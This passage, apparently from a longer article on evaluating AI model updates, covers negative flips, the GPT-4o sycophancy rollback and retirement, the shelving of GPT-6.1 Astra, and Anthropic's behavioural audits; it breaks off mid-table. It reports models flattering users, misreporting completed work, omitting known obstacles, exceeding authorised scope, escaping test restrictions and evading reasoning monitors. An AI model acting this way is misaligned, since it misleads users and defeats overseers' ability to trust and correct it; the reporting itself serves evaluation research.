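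The same results suggest that developers can still learn much about deployed behaviour before release. The simulation produced useful forecasts by taking C from real conversations and reproducing S as closely as possible. It worked best for misbehaviour that is fairly common and visible in a single response. It did not measure whether users could check the answers or whether they made better decisions.

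A simulation that generates each response separately from old prefixes also leaves out changes that develop after release, such as misalignment spreading through a system in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises developers for publishing risk assessments that do not consider whether this could happen.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the objection that companies already measure deployed systems with A/B tests and usage data. They reply that metrics such as retention measure whether a product achieves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. This is a fair criticism of those metrics, but it does not apply to a developer that measures deception or harmful advice in its own traffic.

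Outsiders often cannot tell which system a published result describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of 13 providers. None of them did all three of the following: fully identify the version it had tested, let customers see which version was answering them, and explain which changes would lead to a new evaluation. In small tests, the behaviour of DeepSeek V3 also varied with the service that ran it. *The name is not the model* reports that a safety result obtained through one provider did not hold for a model offered under the same name through another.

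A developer knows which of its versions it tested, but its results also go out of date. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will remain aligned after a later update. A good result for the deployed version therefore does not guarantee a good result for the new one, and a simulation run before release becomes less informative about the system each time the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

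## How updates affect people who relied on the old version

People who use an assistant every day learn where it fails and how to phrase a request so that it succeeds. An update can make that knowledge wrong.

A negative flip is a case that the incumbent handled well and the candidate handles badly, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose that a candidate answers 92 of 100 questions correctly and the incumbent answers 90. The results could look like this:

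| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 86 | 4 |
| Incumbent wrong | 6 | 4 |

The candidate corrects six errors and makes four new ones. The same two averages could also come from two corrections and no new errors, or from ten corrections and eight new errors.

The effect of the four new errors also depends on which users encounter them. If the errors are spread over all users, each user occasionally sees one, but if all four come from the same kind of work, the people who do that work may find the assistant useless.

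### When a better AI makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but it now makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

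To test the idea, researchers had workers from an online marketplace play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

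Each worker saw 150 objects. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin's errors still fell on the same kind of object. For a second group, the errors were limited to a smaller class of those objects, such as small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right.

Compatible updates raised workers' scores. When an update was incompatible, workers' scores dropped and later stabilised. These workers did worse than those whose AI was never updated, because they had to learn a new pattern of AI errors.

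Under these payoffs, a worker can lose most of their earnings until they learn where the updated Marvin fails. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns 4 cents on 80% of objects, or 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update cuts Marvin's errors to 15% of objects, all of which it used to get right. A worker who keeps the old habits now gains 4 cents on 65% of objects and loses 16 cents on 15%, an average of only 0.2 cents per object. After learning the new pattern, the worker earns 3.4 cents per object.

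If learning takes 20 objects, the worker needs 320 objects to earn as much as they would have without the update. The experiment ended after 75, so it could detect the earnings lost while workers adjusted but hardly the later benefit. But a worker who received another such update every 100 objects might never catch up. The game also made errors unusually expensive and gave workers no way to judge an object themselves, as a doctor could judge a patient.

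Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. The score in the table above is 86/90, or 96%. Ordinary training can produce much lower scores. They trained two statistical models to predict deaths in hospital, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000. The second was better overall but kept only 40% of the first one's correct predictions.

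They therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = L + λD.

L is the usual penalty for errors, and D is the same penalty applied only to cases that the old model got right. A new error therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as an old one. In the example with 100 questions, six corrections outweigh four new errors only if a new error counts less than 1.5 times as much as an old one. In the paper's tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing more.

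### Measuring and reducing negative flips

Two models can be equally good and still fail on different cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images.

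The paper's remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs, mainly on images the old model got right. It cut the negative flip rate between two training runs of the same design from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

A more accurate model has fewer errors of any kind, so Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated:

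relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate).

In the example with 100 questions, unrelated errors would produce 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% negative flips. The actual rate is 4%, so the relative rate is 0.56.

Apple researchers later extended this work to language models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 to a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips. They then trained a small add-on for the new model. Wherever the add-on predicted the next piece of text correctly, they steered it towards the new model's predictions, and elsewhere towards the old model's.

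The method cut the negative flip rate by 40%, to 6.10%, but about half of that reduction came from a rise in accuracy, to 79.53%. On the relative measure, the improvement is about 21%. The method did little when the new model was much better than the old one, and it would be hard to apply to a general assistant because it requires separate training for each task.

### Applications that move to a new model

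Many companies build their own software on a developer's model and have to adapt it when the model changes. Studies of these updates need to separate real changes from chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) warns that a flip between right and wrong answers may be noise if it is seen in only a single run. If both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, one run of each will show the old version right and the new one wrong (a negative flip) in 9% of comparisons, even though nothing has changed.

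*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions, asking each one 50 times. All nine combinations of an update and a benchmark showed both real gains and real losses. Where the average score rose, the updated model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions, and where it fell, the updated model did reliably better on up to 10.7%.

Some losses involve requirements that the application's author never wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the requirements that a good answer should meet. Most updates left performance stable or improved it, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. Falls of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not mention. For instance, if the old model happened to give short answers, an author would have had no reason to ask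 for them.

When a language model is used for marking, the prompt also affects how much an update changes the results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and found that a rubric-based prompt led to many more regressions than a simpler prompt for nearly all model families. Developers who use an LLM judge to score behaviour face the same risk when they update the judge, because a candidate model's score may change even if its behaviour does not.

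Adapting an application to a new model takes time. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move. It later reduced this to a couple of weeks by following a fixed procedure of testing, rewriting the prompts that failed and testing again.

Developers can limit the damage by considering negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, when deciding whether to release an update. *AgentDevel* (2026) does this for AI agents by comparing the test cases a new version breaks with those it fixes. A guardrail metric on the average score would not detect new failures if the update fixed more cases than it broke. But a rule that allowed no negative flips would block almost every update, if only because of random variation.

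Another option is to keep the old model for requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. On one mathematics test, selecting requests by the new model's low confidence caught 40% of the negative flips. However, the old model also failed on questions that the new one could answer. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 percentage points.

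These studies mostly test whether answers are correct or follow instructions. A developer could count flips in honesty or sycophancy in the same way.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

A dispute in 2023 showed how hard it can be to decide whether a change is a regression. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results for GPT-4 in the revised version of the study:

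| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Directly answering sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answering opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that require several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing examination | 86.6% | 82.4% |

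Accuracy on the medical questions fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The June version may therefore have corrected the earlier version's answers on up to 4% of all questions, while introducing errors on about 8%.

Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which developers often change by further training. They pointed out that the study had counted code as a failure if the model added any other text, without checking whether the code itself was correct. The June version typically put formatting marks around its code, which stop a program from running unless someone removes them. The revised study found that the code itself had improved.

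The mathematics test had a different flaw. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers and still found a large decline. Their result and Narayanan and Kapoor's can both be right, because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a prime factor below 30, which excluded about 95% of the composite numbers in the range. Chen and colleagues drew from all of them, so the March version could score well by classifying numbers that were even or ended in 5 as composite.

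The June version did worse on this test partly because it did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638 in March. This change in behaviour does not prove that the model had lost an ability. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in a model's behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. The same change in how GPT-4 wrote code could break a program that ran the output directly and help a programmer who read it in a chat window, so whether it was a regression depends on which use the evaluator has in mind. Some of the other changes may have been intended. A developer who wants a model to stay neutral would count fewer answers to opinion questions as an improvement. In Scientific American's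 *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

Format affects how an update is judged. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* found that the latest update it studied lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under loose marking. An evaluator who reports both figures lets readers choose the one that fits their use.

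### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users protested, often under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold or robotic. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the reaction was so strong that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February, and users protested again.

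Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found two main reasons why users resisted losing GPT-4o. Some had built it into their professional work, and others had formed an emotional bond with it. Lai also found that the loss of choice was a major trigger, which turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from the days after the switch from GPT-4o. One English-speaking user wrote that the removal "feels like losing a companion". Another complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself, and wished the earlier one were still available.

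A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Users also discussed how much notice OpenAI gave, how quickly it retired the model and whether the replacement was ready.

These studies explain why people protested, but they cannot show how common such feelings were. People who post under a protest hashtag are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users, and those who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post. A user's report that the new model is colder is also weak evidence that it gives worse support. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* set out to test the users' claims because its authors knew of no published study that had done so. It interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment. Lai's findings suggest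 this is only part of the explanation, since some users had practical reasons to object.

### Whether continuity is part of quality

The argument for counting continuity is based on losses that researchers can measure. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, workers lost money when a more accurate AI made mistakes where they didn't expect them, and Tursio spent months rewriting prompts. Familiarity can also prevent harm, because people who know a system's weaknesses know which answers to check. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even replacing one wrong answer with another harms users, since they may have learned to work around the old mistake.

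Taken that far, the argument would protect faults because people are used to them. Someone who has found a reliable way to get a model's help with fraud loses something when an update blocks it, but that loss should not count against the candidate. Attachment raises a similar problem, because people may be attached to a model because it flatters them. OpenAI had already withdrawn an excessively flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If developers gave full weight to such opposition, the models that made people most dependent would be the hardest to replace.

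A habit can be worth protecting even if it began with a flawed model. A user who loses a working routine or a source of comfort is worse off for a time, even if the candidate is better for most people. It seems reasonable to count this as a transitional harm and weigh it against the candidate's lasting benefits. A new error harms new users as much as existing ones, so it belongs in the candidate's failure rate. Only the extra harm to existing users who didn't expect the error counts as transitional.

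The developer can still release the better model and make the transition easier for users by announcing the change early and running both versions for a while. Lai's finding about the loss of choice suggests that this would have prevented some of the anger over GPT-4o's replacement. But keeping the old version available also exposes people to its failures for longer, which is hard to justify if the update fixes something dangerous.

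An A/B test that compares new users with experienced ones could help the developer distinguish trouble adjusting to the candidate from problems with the candidate itself. If only experienced users do worse with the candidate, and they recover within a few weeks, they mostly needed time to adjust. If new users do worse too, the candidate itself is probably worse for them.

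## Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version was sycophantic, and began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. In September 2026, the company cancelled the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standards for some kinds of behaviour. Each candidate had looked better in some respects than the model it would replace, so people had to decide whether a possible fault outweighed the gains.

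### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The fullest source on the first decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the launch. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, the company typically tests many small training changes separately, combines them in a single model, and evaluates that model before launch.

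Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave. Because the relative weights of these signals shape the finished model, OpenAI has to decide how much each kind of conduct matters relative to the others before anyone tests the candidate.

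The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also found that memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

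Changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each add a signal that favours the flattering answer by 2 points. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 1 point, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 1 point and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and the company's monitoring. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

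### Which checks could stop the launch

The update had gone through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seems helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers found the behaviour slightly off |
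| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and also answers about suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. Among these, it used the tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. For potentially frontier models, the safety checks also cover severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and teams of testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. None of these tests targets a model's tendency to be too eager to please ordinary users.

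The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the candidate partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings among the test's metrics. A model trained on these ratings will tend to score well on them even if its answers have not become more useful. Flattery can also raise the other metrics in the test.

### A category without a test

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Without a score, sycophancy had, in effect, a weight of zero, so the failure was partly one of aggregation. A better formula for combining the scores would not have prevented it, because there was no sycophancy score to include.

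In the earlier example with five categories, the rules disagreed because the candidate did worse on sycophancy. If the developer had never tested sycophancy, the candidate would look like a Pareto improvement, with a mean of 91.25 against the incumbent's 84 and a lowest score of 88 against 70. None of the rules in that comparison would then favour the incumbent, not even those that allow no compensation.

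Scores in other categories could still have given indirect evidence about sycophancy if they tended to correlate with it, as they did across the models that Petrova and Burden compared. But GPT-4o became more sycophantic while OpenAI's offline tests of its behaviour generally looked good. This does not contradict Petrova and Burden's result, because OpenAI's tests differed from theirs.

Testing each training change more carefully would also not have been enough. In the reward-signal example, neither change alone gives flattery the higher reward, so a sycophancy test after each one might have revealed little. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, where the problem was visible, but did not test for sycophancy.

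OpenAI could have found that its release tests didn't cover sycophancy by comparing them with the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages it. Developers can repeat this comparison whenever they revise the tests or the spec. It cannot reveal misbehaviour that nobody has written down, so OpenAI's later deployment simulations include an open-ended search for new kinds.

### The testers' warning

Only the hands-on testing, which OpenAI's staff informally call "vibe checks", picked up a problem. In these checks, experienced designers of model behaviour who know the Model Spec well talk with each candidate at length to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

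OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and the positive results of the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

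The warning is easier to interpret in hindsight. A complaint about tone could have been a matter of taste, and "slightly off" doesn't identify a harm that anyone could weigh against the measured gains. But without abandoning the update, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while the testers collected the answers that bothered them and colleagues looked for a pattern. If someone had suspected sycophancy, OpenAI could have compared the update directly with the incumbent on a few hundred conversations in which users present bad plans or false beliefs.

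After the rollback, OpenAI began treating problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics such as A/B tests look good. It also began to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try some models early and give direct feedback.

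The new rule is less strict than a veto for every tester, because OpenAI also says that it will approve each model's behaviour by "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals". Good results could therefore still outweigh a warning. OpenAI does not specify in its announcement who may block a launch, how serious a concern must be to justify that, or what would resolve it. The rule mainly stops the people in charge from treating good metrics as sufficient reason to ignore a concern about behaviour.

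### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was testing more kinds of behaviour before release. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 would have replaced, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, the second of which includes a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping to the actions that the user has permitted. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. It had strengthened its alignment training and thresholds after its agents escaped a security test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

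On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it reports back to users about the work it has done.

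The more alarming details come from other outlets' summaries of a Wall Street Journal report. According to these, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. None of these articles gives a failure rate, a threshold or an example conversation. "Deceptive" could therefore mean anything from leaving out a failed step to inventing a result, and readers cannot tell how far the model fell short.

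NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the candidate had also made progress on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The gain and the loss may be connected, because an agent that looks for a way around an obstacle, rather than leaving the work unfinished, may use a tool or an account that the user never approved. Persistence is thus a propensity that a model can have too little or too much of, like the risk aversion discussed at the start. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

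OpenAI applied something closer to the floors described earlier than to a weighted mean, which could have let the gain in persistence offset the losses on scope and reporting.

### What has happened since

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model. It had separately paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent in training got past its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for complex professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a more efficient model.

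The new release suggests that poor reporting does not always disqualify a model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, which found that both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported on its work, but seven weeks later it released a model that was worse than the incumbent in one aspect of reporting.

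The two decisions may still be consistent. The regression in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller, or OpenAI may consider it less serious to omit an obstacle than to misreport an action. The company may instead have accepted some loss in exchange for other improvements. Outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, and the threshold OpenAI applied, to tell these explanations apart.

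Other regressions did not stop a release either. When resistance to jailbreaks declined in GPT-6.2, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had already been harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it while continuing to investigate. OpenAI therefore fixes some regressions, accepts others with additional safeguards, and treats a few as reasons to withhold a model.

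Mowshowitz, however, thinks the similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores may not mean that the two models behave similarly in use.

### The case for and against vetoes

In April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a release because it gave good results more weight than a warning. In September 2026, it withheld GPT-6.1 because the model failed on some behaviours, despite progress elsewhere. OpenAI may have learned from the first case, and it had certainly made deception more important. Its tests for deception rarely affected a launch in 2025, but misleading reports about completed work were one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1.

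But the two warnings were of different kinds. The testers of GPT-4o had an impression that they could not fully explain, while GPT-6.1 fell short on behaviours that OpenAI had already defined and tested in the model's predecessor. The second decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would now stop an update that passes every test but that its experts dislike. The stakes also differed, because GPT-6.1 would have acted on users' behalf with software tools, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for what its agents had done during testing.

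One argument against qualitative vetoes is that most warnings may be false alarms. Suppose that 5% of candidates have a serious hidden fault, and that expert testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the testers would object to 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of their warnings would be justified. The problem grows with the number of people who can block a launch, as it does with the number of guardrail metrics.

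Delaying an update also harms users, because they are left with the current model's faults until the release. For example, if the update reduces false medical advice, users miss that improvement for as long as it is held back.

Vetoes based on impressions can also give a few employees power that nobody can check. OpenAI acknowledges that its hands-on testing involves "judgment and taste". A tester who likes a warm tone might object to an update that makes the model less flattering, just as many users later complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. If testers don't have to give reasons, their colleagues can't tell a valuable warning from a personal preference, and developers don't know what to fix.

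These are good arguments against letting any single objection end a release, but weaker ones against letting it cause a short delay. In the example, a veto on every warning blocks 95 sound candidates and 30 faulty ones, so it is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless block. If a follow-up test confirms 90% of the real faults and wrongly fails 10% of the sound candidates, the developer stops 27 faulty candidates and about 10 sound ones, and only delays the other 85 or so sound ones.

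Requiring testers to give reasons would address much of the concern about taste. They could have a few days to produce conversations that show the problem and to describe what is wrong with them. Other people could then judge the conversations without knowing which version wrote which answer. If the judges confirmed the problem, the developer would add a new category to its tests and measure later candidates on it. Otherwise, the launch could go ahead.

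Expert testers therefore have a role that no formula can fill. Weights, floors and guardrails apply only to categories chosen in advance, whereas a person talking with a model can notice a problem outside those categories. GPT-4o's testers noticed the problem only vaguely, but no other check before launch gave any sign of it.

### What OpenAI's own account can establish

The GPT-4o case is a single well-documented failure, but it is enough to show that good offline evaluations and a favourable A/B test do not guarantee that an update is an improvement. OpenAI's account is credible on this point because the company was admitting an error and had publicly withdrawn the update.

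Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed one change at a time and measured sycophancy again. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch flattery that people grow tired of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

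The posts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The shorter one mentions that OpenAI uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the longer one describes an additional reward signal based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. The answer matters for working out which change caused the harm, and only OpenAI has the records to settle the question.

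One case also cannot show how reliable the testers' impressions are. OpenAI examined this warning because the update failed. If testers had found several earlier updates slightly off and those had turned out well, OpenAI would have had reason to discount this warning. Readers would need to know how often testers object and how often they are right.

There is even less evidence about GPT-6.1, because the public never used it. Outsiders can't see when a company wrongly withholds a model, whereas a wrong release eventually leads to complaints. A company that learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to add vetoes and never discover which ones were unnecessary. OpenAI could correct for this by recording every warning before a launch decision, along with the conversations that prompted it, and comparing these records with what happened later. It would also have to keep testing some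 of the candidates it withheld, because otherwise it would never find a false alarm in the records.

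## Anthropic's alignment audits: lower rates of misconduct, higher assessed risk

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company described it as its best-aligned model so far, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Later models set new records on Anthropic's main test of conduct, yet in August the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". A model can behave better and still pose more risk, because the test measures behaviour in simulated situations, while the risk also depends on what the model can do and what people use it for.

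### How the audit works

Anthropic calls the test an automated behavioural audit. It works much like Bloom but covers dozens of categories at once. To test Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic started from about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. In each session, a language model called the investigator turned a description into a simulated situation and probed the tested model's behaviour in it. The investigator could play the user, write the system prompt, make up the output of software tools, and return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different approach. In some sessions, the tested model worked with real programs on an isolated computer.

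Anthropic used two investigator models and ran each scenario twice, so every tested model went through about 3,200 sessions. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, scored the transcripts. Most of the scoring categories are kinds of misconduct, such as helping with fraud, flattering the user or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Others are good traits, such as warmth, or signs that the results may be unreliable, such as reasoning that is hard to follow.

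The judge scores every transcript on every category, except where a category cannot apply. Even a conversation about someone's savings gets a score for political propaganda, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Suppose that scores run from 1 (no misconduct) to 10, and that only 2% of scenarios give the model an opportunity to help with fraud. If a model's score rises from 1 to 5 in all of those scenarios, its average for fraud rises only from 1 to 1.08. With twice as many fraud scenarios, the same model would average 1.16. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, and it runs several earlier models through the same scenarios.

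### Who sets the weights

The audit's headline measure is "misaligned behaviour", which Anthropic defines as a catch-all for many forms of concerning behaviour, including help with human misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic lists it alongside the other categories and defines it in words instead of a formula, so the judge seems to give each transcript a separate score for it, which Anthropic averages over all sessions.

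Another test of Opus 5 does use a formula. The net score on a set of factual questions is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher, so it had the better net score. If those figures are percentage points, it would have scored worse than Opus 4.8 under a formula that subtracted two points for each wrong answer. Readers who prefer a different penalty for wrong answers can recalculate the score.

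They cannot do that with the catch-all score, because its weights are implicit. Some of them depend on the judge's opinion of each transcript. If one model helps with a small fraud and another refuses but lies about the reason, the judge decides which deserves the worse mark. A new judge may decide differently even with the same instructions.

The choice of scenarios also weights the average. For Opus 5, 163 of the roughly 1,600 scenarios continued real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic and its safety work. These scenarios have about 10% of the weight in the average, however rare such opportunities are in normal use.

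Letting the judge form an overall opinion has advantages over averaging the category scores. If a transcript gets a 10 for one serious act of misconduct and a 1 in 39 other categories, the arithmetic mean is only 1.2, but the judge can still give it a 10 overall. The judge can also consider whether some kinds of misconduct are worse together, such as flattery and invented evidence, and avoid counting one lie under several headings.

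Anthropic could estimate the weights by fitting a statistical model that predicts the catch-all mark from the other marks across thousands of transcripts. The weights could then be used to calculate, for example, how much sycophancy would change the catch-all mark by the same amount as a given level of help with fraud. The estimates would hold only for that judge and that mix of scenarios.

The weights given to different behaviours matter most when a model improves on some and worsens on others, as was the case for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic called it a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily and was more willing to believe claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely to ignore explicit constraints, misrepresent the contents of files, or falsely claim that it had finished a task.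 A company that uses the model only for its own programming might give these improvements more weight and prefer Mythos 5.1.

### The verdicts of 2026

In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as often overall as its predecessor, although some kinds of conduct were worse. Anthropic's next assessments were mostly more favourable.

| Model | Anthropic's judgement of its conduct | Assessed risk from misalignment |
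|---|---|---|
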